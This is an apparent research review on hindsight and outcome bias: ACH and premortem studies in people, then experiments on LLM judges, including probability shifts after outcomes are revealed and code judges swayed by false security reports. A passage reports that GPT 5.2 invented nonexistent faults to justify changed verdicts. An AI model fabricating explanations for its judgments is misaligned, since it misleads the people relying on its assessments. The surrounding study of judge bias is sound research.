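Karvetski and Mandel found no advantage for the ACH group on any of the tests. People in both groups gave pairs of probabilities that added up to more than 100%, treated mirror-image cases differently, and were too cautious in following the evidence. The ACH users also gave weight to claims that were about as likely to be false as true, which should have counted for neither side.

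Karvetski and Mandel had found in an earlier experiment with Irwin that ACH users tend to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence. This could matter a great deal when the judge has been told the outcome. If the matrix has one row for a patient's death, another for the family's complaint and a third for the hospital's inquiry, a single event counts three times.

*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* by Wilcox and Mandel (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH has "little to no overall benefit on judgment quality" and may even do harm. Mandel had worked on several of those experiments, so independent evidence is especially useful. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* by Otzipka and Volbert (2026) provides some. Its 159 participants, who all knew something about assessing witness credibility,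 reviewed a child sexual abuse case as if they were experts working for the defence, the accessory prosecution (which represents the victim) or the court. Those on the defence side put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the child's statement. ACH had no significant effect on this difference in emphasis or on the credibility ratings.

The comparison group in that experiment followed the standard German procedure, which also involves testing alternative hypotheses, but more loosely. The experiment therefore tested whether the matrix adds anything to considering alternatives, and its result is not evidence that considering alternatives is useless.

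### What defenders say

Heuer fell back on the claim that structured techniques almost certainly do no harm and probably do some good. The tribe experiment counts against this view, because analysts who had taken the course were much less likely to use the base rates. In *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), the Federation of American Scientists cited Folker's trial as evidence of a significant advantage for ACH, but the method helped with only one of the trial's two problems.

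Defenders can also object that laboratory tasks leave out what makes ACH useful, such as deception, missing facts and hypotheses nobody has thought of. Dhami and colleagues reply that a tidy task should suit the method better than a messy one, since the analyst can easily rate how well each fact fits. This is persuasive about the scoring but less so about the first step, generating hypotheses, because the tribe task supplied all four in advance and nearly everyone in both groups considered them all. If ACH mainly helps by making people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, this experiment could not have detected that benefit.

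There is very little evidence for or against another claim, that ACH helps groups discuss their disagreements. In the one group study that Dhami and colleagues review, all nine groups used ACH, so there was nothing to compare them with.

The best remaining argument for ACH is transparency. Heuer recommended it for controversial questions because it leaves an audit trail. Houck makes a similar case for forensic science in *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels*, because he thinks explicit reasoning is easier to challenge. Keatley (2025), in *Prioritizing patterns in evidence*, applies the method to a real homicide and argues that it helps investigators who have too many theories to pursue at once. A matrix gives a reviewer something to check, but more than a third of the trained analysts gave a final answer that did not match their own matrix, so the matrix may not show the reasons for the verdict.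 The Dutch supervisors' written feedback had the same limitation.

### The premortem

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a meeting held before a project begins, in which the leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, team members write down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally not mention out of politeness. They then take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons are recorded, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the planned military software would not run properly on the laptops used in the field.

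Part of the premortem's benefit is social. Klein thinks projects fail partly because people with doubts are reluctant to voice them, and the premortem makes it safe to do so. A single judge model works alone, so it could gain only from the other part, which is treating a future event as if it had already happened. Klein calls this prospective hindsight.

Klein supports the technique with a study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). He writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins, in *The premortem*, compared this sentence with the study and found that it had measured the number of reasons people gave. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so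 the study provides no evidence about correctness.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem. Collins reports that 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five approaches. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing both its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, the premortem group's confidence also recovered the most.

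Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. People often are when they judge their own plans, but the students were evaluating someone else's plan, and the experiment could not show how well that plan would have worked. A judge model that marks every decision down after a premortem would pass the same test.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, tested whether people need to imagine failure or whether imagining any definite result would do. They gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a possible security breach. Some imagined that it had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and some did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure lost significantly more confidence than those who did the unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did the premortem alone lost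 about as much confidence as those who did it in groups. This is mildly encouraging for using premortems with a single judge, although a sample that small could not rule out a moderate difference.

The trial by Gallop and colleagues (2016) has the best measure of quality. According to Collins, they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and the others brainstormed. A panel that did not know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility, and checked whether the team had foreseen the serious problems that arose in the real project on which the exercise was based. The premortem teams did better on both counts. There were only about 20 teams, but this is good evidence that the premortem helps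 people think of things that could go wrong.

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021), working with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, ran four studies in which 2,345 people made predictions about sports or set goals for their health or for solving anagrams. A premortem made participants less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but it also made them more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. It did not lead them to do more to improve their results.

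Gandhi interprets this as self-protection. If that is right, a judge grading someone else's decision should not show the same tendency. If a judge model did produce mostly external causes, considering luck would be appropriate when a sound decision turned out badly, but it would give a careless decision maker an excuse.

### Certainty before and after the event

Debiasing a judge requires the opposite of a premortem. Roese and Vohs describe hindsight bias as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event. A planner doing a premortem deliberately gives up that uncertainty, because treating the failure as a fact makes it easier to find reasons for it. A judge who has read that the patient died has already lost that uncertainty and needs to recover it.

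Mitchell and her colleagues' finding also suggests one way hindsight bias could arise. If certainty leads people to produce more explanations, a reader who knows the ending will have more explanations for it than one who doesn't, and people who have explained an outcome tend to think it was more likely. When a planner imagines failure and explains it, the resulting exaggerated sense of risk may offset overconfidence. A judge who knows that the plan failed has no such overconfidence to offset, so the same exaggeration makes the decision look worse.

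For example, suppose the engineer finds that the freezer's compressor broke down. Three weeks earlier, the clinic's manager had postponed the freezer's yearly service by a month and used the money to hire an extra nurse during a flu outbreak. Before deciding, she had got the maker's figures, which correctly put the risk of a breakdown that month at 2% with the service and 3% without it. A nearby hospital had offered to store the vaccines for free, but she had not accepted. A judge now has to rate her decision.

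ACH could help or hurt, depending on the question. If the judge applies it to why the vaccines spoiled, it will end up with a well-supported cause, and a satisfying cause tends to make an outcome look more predictable. It is better to apply ACH to the decision, using explanations such as these:

- The manager weighed the risk sensibly.
- She took a careless gamble.
- She never thought about the risk.

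The maker's figures count heavily against the last explanation, and the hospital's offer counts somewhat against the first. The risk of a breakdown was 3% whichever explanation is true, so the breakdown fits all three equally well. The judge would therefore discard the breakdown at step 4 and reach its verdict without it.

That depends on the judge scoring the breakdown correctly. A judge with hindsight bias may feel that a sensible manager would have foreseen it and score it as inconsistent with a sensible decision. The bias then becomes part of a numerical total, which makes it look more objective. If the judge also lists the spoiled vaccines and the cancelled appointments, the judge counts the same bias three times.

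A standard premortem doesn't help here. Asking the judge to assume that the freezer failed and explain why would only make it describe what really happened, and its list would probably begin with the missed service. To counter hindsight bias, the prompt has to reverse the outcome: "Assume that the freezer ran normally all month, and explain why." The reasons are easy to find, since 97% of such months pass without a breakdown and the freezer was only two years old. Slovic and Fischhoff did something similar when they asked readers to explain the opposite result.

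The ordinary premortem suits a judge who has learned that the freezer survived the month. Imagining a failure would remind that judge of the unused hospital storage, which is a fair criticism whatever happened. A developer therefore has to ask the judge to imagine the opposite of the ending it has read, or run the premortem before revealing the ending. Using the failure version on every item could lower the scores after both endings without changing the gap between them.

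### Predictions for judge models

The experiments on people support five predictions about judge models, though some of these predictions depend on features of human psychology that a model may not have.

1. **An ignore instruction will do little.** Instructions of this kind did little for Fischhoff's readers or for Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors. Bernstein and colleagues treat the difficulty of ignoring what one knows as the common feature of hindsight bias and its relatives, among which they include outcome bias. The prediction may be too pessimistic for models. A person's memory of the facts can shift after they hear the ending, whereas a model still has the original text in its prompt and can go back to it. But the ending is in the prompt too.

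2. **One or two alternatives will reduce the bias without removing it.** This is what happened with Slovic and Fischhoff's readers, with the neuropsychologists and, when the second ending was ready-made, with readers of the flood story. The Gurkha experiment gives the weakest support. This prediction has a good chance of carrying over to models, because it depends mostly on what the alternatives say, and a model can take account of that as a reader does.

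3. **Long lists will backfire only if the judge experiences difficulty.** This follows from the fluency account, which rests on shaky evidence even for people. No other prediction here depends so heavily on a mechanism that a model may lack. If a model does become more biased after writing ten alternatives, the likelier cause is their content. One could check by giving the finished list to a fresh copy of the model. If content is the cause, the copy should become more biased as well.

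4. **Asking for alternative acts may raise blame.** The grounds are Kirfel and colleagues' result with lists written by a language model, and Roese and Olson's finding about thoughts that supply a cause, such as "if she had serviced the freezer, it would have kept working". Neither finding depends on feelings or memory. A model that can think of more options than a person may even show a larger effect.

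5. **A formal procedure will add less than its users believe.** ACH made analysts' work look more thorough without making their answers more accurate. Part of the trouble was human inconsistency, since only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule in the same way throughout. A model may well follow the steps more faithfully. That would do nothing about the missing base rates or the double counting, so a faithful model could make the same error every time, with a complete matrix to support it.

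## Hindsight tests on recent models

Experiment B in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, by An-Sheng Jhang, directly tests the prediction that an ignore instruction will have little effect on current models. The prediction was wrong for several of them. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis rules on 22 October 2026, before collecting the main data, and finished the runs in November. The experiment asks models for probabilities, not grades, so its results apply to hindsight bias but not to outcome bias.

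### Ninety situations, two outcomes each

The items come from COPA, a public collection of short everyday situations for testing common sense about causes. Each item describes a situation and two things that might follow from it. Jhang used 15 items for practice and 90 for the experiment proper. The paper does not reprint them, but this invented item has the same form:

- **Situation:** A boy dropped his phone in a puddle.
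- **Outcome 1:** The phone stopped working.
- **Outcome 2:** He dried it on his shirt.

Both outcomes could happen, or neither, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. For each outcome, the model answers under four conditions, each time in a new call:

- **Foresight (F):** The prompt gives the situation and asks how likely the outcome is.
- **Outcome with an ignore instruction (HI):** The prompt reveals that the phone stopped working, tells the model to set that aside, and asks it to reconstruct a prediction "from the situation alone".
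- **Outcome without an ignore instruction (HP):** The prompt reveals the outcome and asks for the same reconstruction, but does not tell the model to set anything aside.
- **Outcome with the question repeated (PO):** The prompt reveals the outcome and then simply asks the foresight question again.

The main measure is the hindsight shift, averaged over the two outcomes:

b = ½ × [(HI₁ − F₁) + (HI₂ − F₂)]

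Suppose a model gives the broken phone a probability of 55% in foresight and 60% after learning that the phone broke. It gives the shirt 80% in foresight and 82% after learning that the boy used it. The average shift, b, is then (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 points, and hindsight bias makes b positive.

The repeated question needs a different measure. If the prompt has just stated that the phone stopped working, the right answer to "How likely is it that the phone stopped working?" is 100%, so Jhang counts any shortfall from 100% as an error.

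### The results

Jhang ran six configurations (a model plus its settings), two of which are Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort. All figures in the table are in percentage points, and the shift without the instruction is the sum of the two columns before it.

| Configuration | Shift with ignore instruction | Rise when the instruction is dropped | Shift without the instruction | Error when the question is repeated |
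|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | 48.3 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | −1.9 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | −4.0 | 0.9 | −3.1 | 24.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | 54.1 | 46.4 | 6.0 |

With the ignore instruction, none of the six showed hindsight bias on average. Jhang had registered a test for it in GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet and both Flash settings, and all four gave lower probabilities than in foresight, the reverse of the bias. The four shifts were small, though. All were below the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest size of interest, and the 95% interval for Flash at low effort just reaches zero. Fischhoff's readers, given a similar instruction, still gave probabilities 9.2 points too high.

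Dropping the instruction raised the answers in every configuration. Only the two smallest rises, 3.93 points in Sonnet and 0.85 in Flash at high effort, were from registered tests, so the registered results alone would suggest that the instruction barely matters. Jhang had simulated each test on the practice items and kept only those that seemed to have enough statistical power, which excluded GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b and Flash at low effort. Qwen3 was included only for description. The rises of around 50 points are therefore descriptive, but there is little doubt that they are large, since the interval for GPT-6.1 Sol runs from 44 to 52.

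### Two readings of one question

If the 46-point shift were hindsight bias, it would be more than four times the average in Fischhoff's first experiment. More likely, GPT-6.1 Sol was answering a different question. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, a model can interpret a request for a probability as asking for the current probability given everything in the prompt, including the outcome stated there as fact.

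The last column of the table fits this explanation. When Jhang revealed an outcome and repeated the question, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 100% every time. The three configurations with the largest shifts all gave the reported outcome a probability near 100%. Sonnet and Flash at high effort, whose answers hardly shifted without the instruction, gave an average of about 75% to events the prompt had just reported as having happened. They seem to interpret nearly any question about likelihood as asking how likely the event was beforehand. This interpretation accounts for both columns, but it is an inference from six rows, and Jhang does not make it.

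If this is right, Sonnet's small shift has both a benefit and a drawback in a judge. A model that assigns a 75% probability to an event reported as fact might also give a failed test too little weight when it grades a program. A debiasing prompt would have the same flaw if it made a judge less responsive to outcomes of every kind.

The two Flash settings differ in the same way. At high effort, the shift without the instruction was −3.1, compared with 9.0 at the other setting, but the error on the repeated question was 24.3, compared with 6.2. More reasoning was associated with less hindsight bias, but also with less acceptance of the information in the prompt. Jhang collected some of the high-effort answers in a later batch and did not randomise which items were in it, so differences between batches may have affected the comparison.

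It is unclear why the shifts are negative. Sonnet's shift was close to zero without the instruction and −3.2 points with it, so the instruction may have made it overcorrect. Overcorrection can't be the main reason for Flash's negative shift at high effort, because Flash was already 3.1 points below foresight without the instruction. Jhang mentions the wording of the reconstruction question and the models' possible exposure to the items in training as influences, but does not claim to know which was responsible.

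An average over two outcomes can also hide shifts in opposite directions. If a model raised its estimate for unlikely outcomes and lowered it for likely ones, b could be zero even though knowing the ending had changed every answer. The zero for gpt-oss-120b is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model is unbiased.

### Five numbers instead of one

Jhang also asked every question in a second format, which requests five probability estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model thinks that estimate is. The weights add up to 1, and the final answer is the weighted average. One example in the paper comes from a different experiment, about a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz. GPT-6.1 Sol had to say how likely it was that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, it gave 2%. Asked for five, it gave these:

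| Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 2% | 0.30 |
| 3% | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 1.925%, so in this case the extra numbers made almost no difference. In the hindsight experiment they often did:

| Configuration | Shift with ignore instruction: one number | Five numbers | Error on repeated question: one number | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | −2.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
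| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | −1.4 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | −4.0 | 0.5 | 24.3 | 25.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 25.1 |

The format moved the shift upwards in five of the six configurations. For Flash at high effort, it removed the whole reversal and left a half-point shift towards hindsight bias. For gpt-oss-120b, it created a hindsight bias of 6.2 points where there had been none on average. Some of these results are fragile. The change for Flash at low effort lost statistical significance when Jhang filled in a single missing answer with the least favourable possible value.

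On the repeated question, gpt-oss-120b's error rose by 10.7 points, while Sonnet's fell by 4.2 points. The rise for gpt-oss-120b was the only effect clearly larger than the 5-point threshold among the 45 registered tests in the paper's main experiments.

Part of the deterioration may be arithmetic. A model that would have answered 100% cannot do better, and if it gives five different numbers instead, their average must be lower. But in a later experiment on problems with a correct answer under Bayes' rule, Jhang found that the request itself can change the numbers a model produces. Asking for weights as well as candidates increased the average error by 2.75 points. Averaging the candidates from that same request equally, instead of using their weights, made a difference of only about 0.05 points.

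The same experiment included a prompt that asked only for step-by-step arithmetic. Its average error was 0.8 points, compared with 5.1 for a direct answer and 10.5 for weighted candidates. The problems did not involve hindsight, but the result is a good reason to include a control prompt that asks for reasoning without alternatives.

### Why this is not a test of counterfactual generation

A model can estimate five times how likely the phone was to break without mentioning that it might have survived or giving a reason why. A counterfactual-generation prompt would require it to do both. The model might say, for example, that the puddle was shallow and the phone had a waterproof case. That reason gives the model something to weigh against the known ending, which another estimate of the same event does not.

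Jhang connects the five-number format with studies of the "crowd within", in which the average of one person's repeated estimates can be more accurate than a single estimate. That gain depends on the errors partly cancelling out, so averaging does little for a systematic error like hindsight bias, which pushes all the estimates in the same direction. The five numbers are also not independent guesses when a model writes them in one answer, because the earlier numbers are in its context as it generates the later ones.

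The mixed results therefore count against the broader idea that a judge becomes fairer whenever a prompt makes it consider several possibilities, but not against counterfactual generation.

Experiment B would be easy to extend into a proper test of counterfactual prompts. After revealing that the phone broke, the prompt could ask for one way in which it might have survived, and then for the reconstructed probability. This would be best tried without the ignore instruction, where GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 show a shift of nearly 50 points, because with the instruction there is no average bias to reduce. The test would also need a control prompt that only clarifies which moment the question is about, since asking for alternatives could help just by clearing up that ambiguity.

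### How far the results reach

Jhang notes several limits of Experiment B. COPA has been public since 2011, so the models may have seen the items in training. The shift therefore measures how far an answer moves after disclosure, but the foresight answer may already reflect knowledge of the item. The study includes ratings of each outcome's likelihood by 25 to 30 people, but these are opinions, not correct answers. A nonsignificant result also does not show that the effect is zero.

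Researchers also cannot see the instructions and control settings that companies add to the commercial models they run. For one item, a safety filter blocked all six calls to gpt-oss-120b that disclosed the second outcome, but none of the other ten. If filters tend to block alarming outcomes, a study of bad outcomes could lose the answers it needs.

The models were also fairly inconsistent. When Jhang repeated 96 of the single-number hindsight questions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer both times for 70 of them, and gpt-oss-120b for only 36. Using 90 different situations helps because random variation largely averages out and the result doesn't depend on a single story. This is a clear improvement on the 2023 flooded-farm study, which gave each model the same case a hundred times.

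However, the model does not have to assess anyone's decision in any of the 90 situations. The boy with the phone, for example, has no risk to weigh. The Dutch chest-pain case showed that success with probabilities does not guarantee success with grades.

### Larger surveys of bias

Two surveys are much broader but provide less information about hindsight bias. In one of them, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias. They found evidence of every bias, including hindsight bias, in at least some models.

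Each test presents a management decision in two versions that differ only in the detail meant to trigger the bias. In the test for anchoring, which is the pull of an irrelevant number, a marketing manager sets the budget for a new service. One version opens with the question of whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. A model answers the two versions in separate calls and may reason freely before choosing an option. GPT-4o wrote the scenario details, and a manual check of 300 tests found three with flaws that might have mattered.

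The scoring makes the results hard to compare with Jhang's. Malberg and colleagues use one formula for all 30 biases. Leaving aside a factor that sets the sign and scale, it is:

Score = (distance of answer 1 from its reference value − distance of answer 2 from its reference value) ÷ the larger of the two distances

If the distances are 10 and 30 points, the size of the score is 20/30, or 0.67. Distances of 20 and 60 points give the same score, although the gap between them is twice as large. Like Cohen's d, the score does not show the gap in points. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The survey is best read as evidence that hindsight bias is possible in language models, but it provides little evidence of how large the bias is in current ones.

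Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected over 2.8 million responses from 45 models. The study provides no evidence about hindsight, because its eight biases include neither hindsight bias nor outcome bias. Its method would not suit them very well either, because it classifies single answers as biased or unbiased, and detecting a hindsight shift requires comparing answers given with and without the outcome.

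Two of its results still matter for debiasing prompts. The first concerns confirmation bias, which analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to reduce. Microsoft's Phi-4 avoided the biased answer in 98.9% of the confirmation bias tests, so the method would have had almost nothing to correct. The tests were short multiple-choice problems, such as whether to ask for flu or strep medication, and the bias may be harder to avoid in long investigations.

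The second is that more detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%, but made overattribution worse by up to 8.8%. Overattribution means explaining someone's behaviour by their character when the circumstances may be responsible. Knipper and colleagues give the example of rejecting an irritable job candidate as a poor fit without asking whether something is wrong. A judge of decisions can easily make this mistake. A longer prompt might therefore reduce one bias and increase another, which is a reason to measure other biases besides the one the prompt is meant to reduce.

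### Hindsight in the case file

Jhang, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) compared clinical timelines to see how information from later in a patient's illness affects models' judgments. The judgments shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias, though some of that shift may be legitimate learning.

In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) look for hindsight instead in the materials of benchmarks that assess AI systems acting as doctors. The system reads a short description of a patient, orders examinations, receives the results and names a diagnosis. The builders usually base the description on a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known. If the system orders an examination that the patient never had, another model invents the result, often with the final diagnosis in its prompt.

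Builders have worried mostly about the invented results. Across 27,489 emergency admissions, Zhu and colleagues found that giving the simulator the diagnosis had a negligible effect on how strongly its laboratory results pointed to the right answer, at most 1.4 percentage points. The description of the patient mattered far more. Four models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses after reading different accounts of the same 1,053 patients:

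| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Record reconstructed from what was known on arrival | 25.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Removing the names of diagnoses barely changed these gaps. The useful clues included symptoms and synonyms, such as "melena" (black stools), which points to bleeding in the gut. Rewriting the arrival record in the style of the summaries raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so style did not explain the difference.

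An earlier registered test of the summaries found no effect on its main measure. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to comparing probabilities from two classifiers that were calibrated differently. They then registered a replication on 1,091 other patients and found gaps of 11.1 and 18.1 points, which makes the finding fairly secure for these models. They stress that the gaps are upper limits on hindsight, because the database doesn't record what patients told the emergency doctor on arrival, and some of the extra detail may have come from that conversation.

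This matters for anyone who builds a foresight condition out of real files. The Dutch trainee, for example, treats breathlessness as pneumonia and never checks for a clot. If the patient later collapses, the doctor who writes the summary may include a sore calf that would have seemed irrelevant after a recovery. If the collapse is then deleted from the file, the sore calf remains, and a judge who reads the file will be too harsh even without knowing the ending. Comparing that judge with judges who do know the ending will therefore understate the bias.

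A counterfactual-generation prompt can't fix this, because the model would imagine alternatives from a description already slanted towards one of them. Fischhoff, van Sassen and colleagues, and Kneer and Skoczeń largely avoided the problem by writing one description and attaching different endings to it.

### Where the bias could come from

Malberg and colleagues think human biases probably enter language models through training on text, instructions and feedback from people. This is plausible, but unlike more specific explanations, it doesn't give testable predictions about when a model will show hindsight bias.

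**Hindsight in the training text.** Editors write most encyclopaedia articles about a disaster after it has happened, when they know which warnings to mention. A model trained on many such Wikipedia articles could learn that disasters usually have visible warnings. The clinical audit gives this idea some support, since it found that texts written afterwards can contain a lot of information about the outcome even without stating it.

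But if this explanation were right, the bias would be present before anyone reveals an outcome. A model trained on accounts of a famous bankruptcy would also rate the danger too high in the foresight condition, which would make the measured shift smaller. This explanation also doesn't account for why adding one instruction lowers GPT-6.1 Sol's answers by 48 points. The training text could still matter when a model explains a known disaster, because the model can repeat causes given in that text. Comparing famous events with invented ones would help show how much the training text contributes.

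**Imitation of published experiments.** Existing data give little support to the idea that models' answers on hindsight tests come from published experiments in their training data. A model may have been trained on Fischhoff's Gurkha passage, in print since 1975, and on the results. It could then reproduce the human error or match the test to its textbook answer, and an explanation that allows either result is hard to refute. But in the flood experiment, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 blamed the unlucky farmer far more when both endings were side by side, whereas most people treated the two farmers alike. Models copying the published findings should not have departed from them so sharply. In Jhang's study, the published ratings of the COPA outcomes are ordinary judgments of likelihood, so the models had no hindsight answers to copy for those items.

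**An ambiguous question** best explains the largest shifts in Jhang's data, for the reasons given above. This explanation predicts that a phrase such as "before anyone knew what would happen" would have much of the effect of a full instruction to ignore the outcome. It explains outcome bias poorly, because grading a decision doesn't involve estimating a probability at any particular moment.

Jhang suggests that the known outcome may compete with the original facts for the model's attention, or that the model may rationalise an answer it has already chosen. These mechanisms would be the closest to hindsight bias in people. Jhang calls them hypotheses because the study recorded only the models' answers, not their internal processes.

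Each explanation calls for a different remedy. An ambiguous question needs clearer wording, and a model that recognises a published experiment needs to be tested on new stories. Asking for alternatives is most promising if a model neglects facts that pointed to a different outcome, because the request prompts it to consider them. It could backfire if the model has learned from histories of disasters to find a cause for every outcome. Asked how the phone might have survived, such a model may reply that the boy should have held it more tightly, and then treat his loose grip as another reason the phone was bound to break.

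## Judges of code and essays that are shown a result

The boy with the wet phone had handed in no work, so his case can't show whether an outcome changes a grade. A direct test would give a judge model the same program twice, saying once that it ran smoothly and once that it caused an outage, and compare the scores. An essay could be tested the same way, described once as having won a prize and once as having been rejected. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The nearest studies leave the work unchanged and add other information, such as the result of a security check, an earlier score or a label saying who wrote it.

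### The same code, passed and failed

In the closest study of code, *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 C and C++ functions with a known vulnerability and 435 harmless counterparts. In one prompt, they told the models that the code had or had not passed "the pre-merge security checks", which developers run before adding new code to a product. In another, they said that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. They presented every function with both the good and the bad report, so half of the reports were false, but the models could not tell this from the prompt.

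The table shows the percentage-point rise in the share of functions each model called vulnerable when the report changed from good to bad.

| Model | Failed check: vulnerable code | Failed check: harmless code | VULNERABLE label: vulnerable code | VULNERABLE label: harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 40.9 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 25.4 | 20.3 |
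| Qwen3 Coder | 9.7 | 8.5 | 27.7 | 24.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 21.6 | 22.3 | −9.4 | −13.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | −0.5 | −1.4 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 28.1 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.8 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

A real failed security check is evidence that code is vulnerable, for the same reason as the failed test in the Bayes example, so a judge that treats the report as genuine should respond to it. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge this but still consider the shifts a bias. Their main argument is that a bad report should only make a model examine the code more closely, which would turn up nothing in harmless code. False alarms should therefore not rise, yet they rose about as much as correct detections.

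That argument is incomplete because a report can also serve as testimony. The models could barely tell vulnerable code from safe code. Only about half of the functions they flagged were vulnerable, which is what guessing would achieve on this balanced set. A judge that can't tell the two kinds of code apart has good reason to trust a failed check equally for both. By that standard, the average rise of 12 to 13 points after a failed check looks small.

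Other results are harder to justify. GPT 5.2 found fewer vulnerabilities when the prompt labeled the code VULNERABLE, which makes sense only if the model treated the label as a trick. Some models also reported nonexistent faults that fit a verdict. In a related test, GPT 5.2 changed nine verdicts from safe to vulnerable after being told that a security expert had written the code. All nine functions were vulnerable, but it identified the real problem in only two of them and was clearly wrong in five.

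Shahriar and colleagues did not test hindsight bias, because reviewers who check code before a merge don't usually know how it will turn out. The missing experiment should cover reviews done after an outage, when the reviewer already knows the result.

### Reassurances and alarms

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) used functions from the same dataset but made the reports more specific. Their program wrote notes about individual operations in the code, such as whether an earlier line checks that a number is within range. They then falsified some notes. A false reassurance reported a safety check that the vulnerable code lacked, and a false alarm reported that patched code lacked a safety check it actually had.

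Deepseek-chat caught 64% of vulnerable functions when given false reassurances, down from 75% when given true notes about the same operations. False alarms did no harm and raised the share of patched functions it correctly cleared from 67% with true notes to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances. In a replication on seven other models, false reassurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe" on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

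When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the main problem was that it didn't check the reassurances without being asked.

Most of Shahriar's models raised more false alarms when told only "did not pass", whereas Liu and Gao's models raised fewer false alarms when shown a warning about a particular line. This is most likely because a model can check a claim about a line but not a bare statement that something failed. A developer who shows a judge a test failure should therefore include the input that caused it and the program's output.

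It is debatable whether accepting a false reassurance is a bias. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) reserve "bias" for verdicts that change with something irrelevant to the task, and use "error" for cases where a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess quality. A note about a safety check is relevant, so a judge that believes a false one isn't biased in this sense. But deepseek-chat could usually have seen that the note was false, so its mistake isn't simply an error either, and is closer to negligence.

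### A judge with a weak eye for faults

How much a judge should rely on a reported result depends on how well it can assess the work without it. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Most models recognised over 96% of the valid comments but under 25% of the invalid ones.

Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge could miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy. A judge that recognised exactly 96% of valid comments and caught 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but recognised only 83.8% of the valid ones.

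Suppose a judge had the same rates when assessing programs, so that it approved 96% of correct programs and 75% of incorrect ones. If it started out 80% confident in a program and then found nothing wrong with it, its confidence should hardly change:

P(correct | judge approves) = (0.80 × 0.96) / (0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75) ≈ 0.84

If the judge is then told that the program failed a test as reliable as the one in the earlier example, its confidence that the program is correct should fall to about 10%. It should accept the test result over its own reading of the code.

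A judge that misses the fault in a failing program could go wrong in two ways. It might blame the test and keep its high mark. Asking for other explanations of the failure could encourage this, since "the test was unreliable" is an easy answer for such a judge. Or it might lower the mark and invent a fault to justify the change, as GPT 5.2 did. The student would then get a fair mark but a misleading explanation. A false report that the program had passed would be worse, because the judge would rarely notice a fault that contradicted the report.

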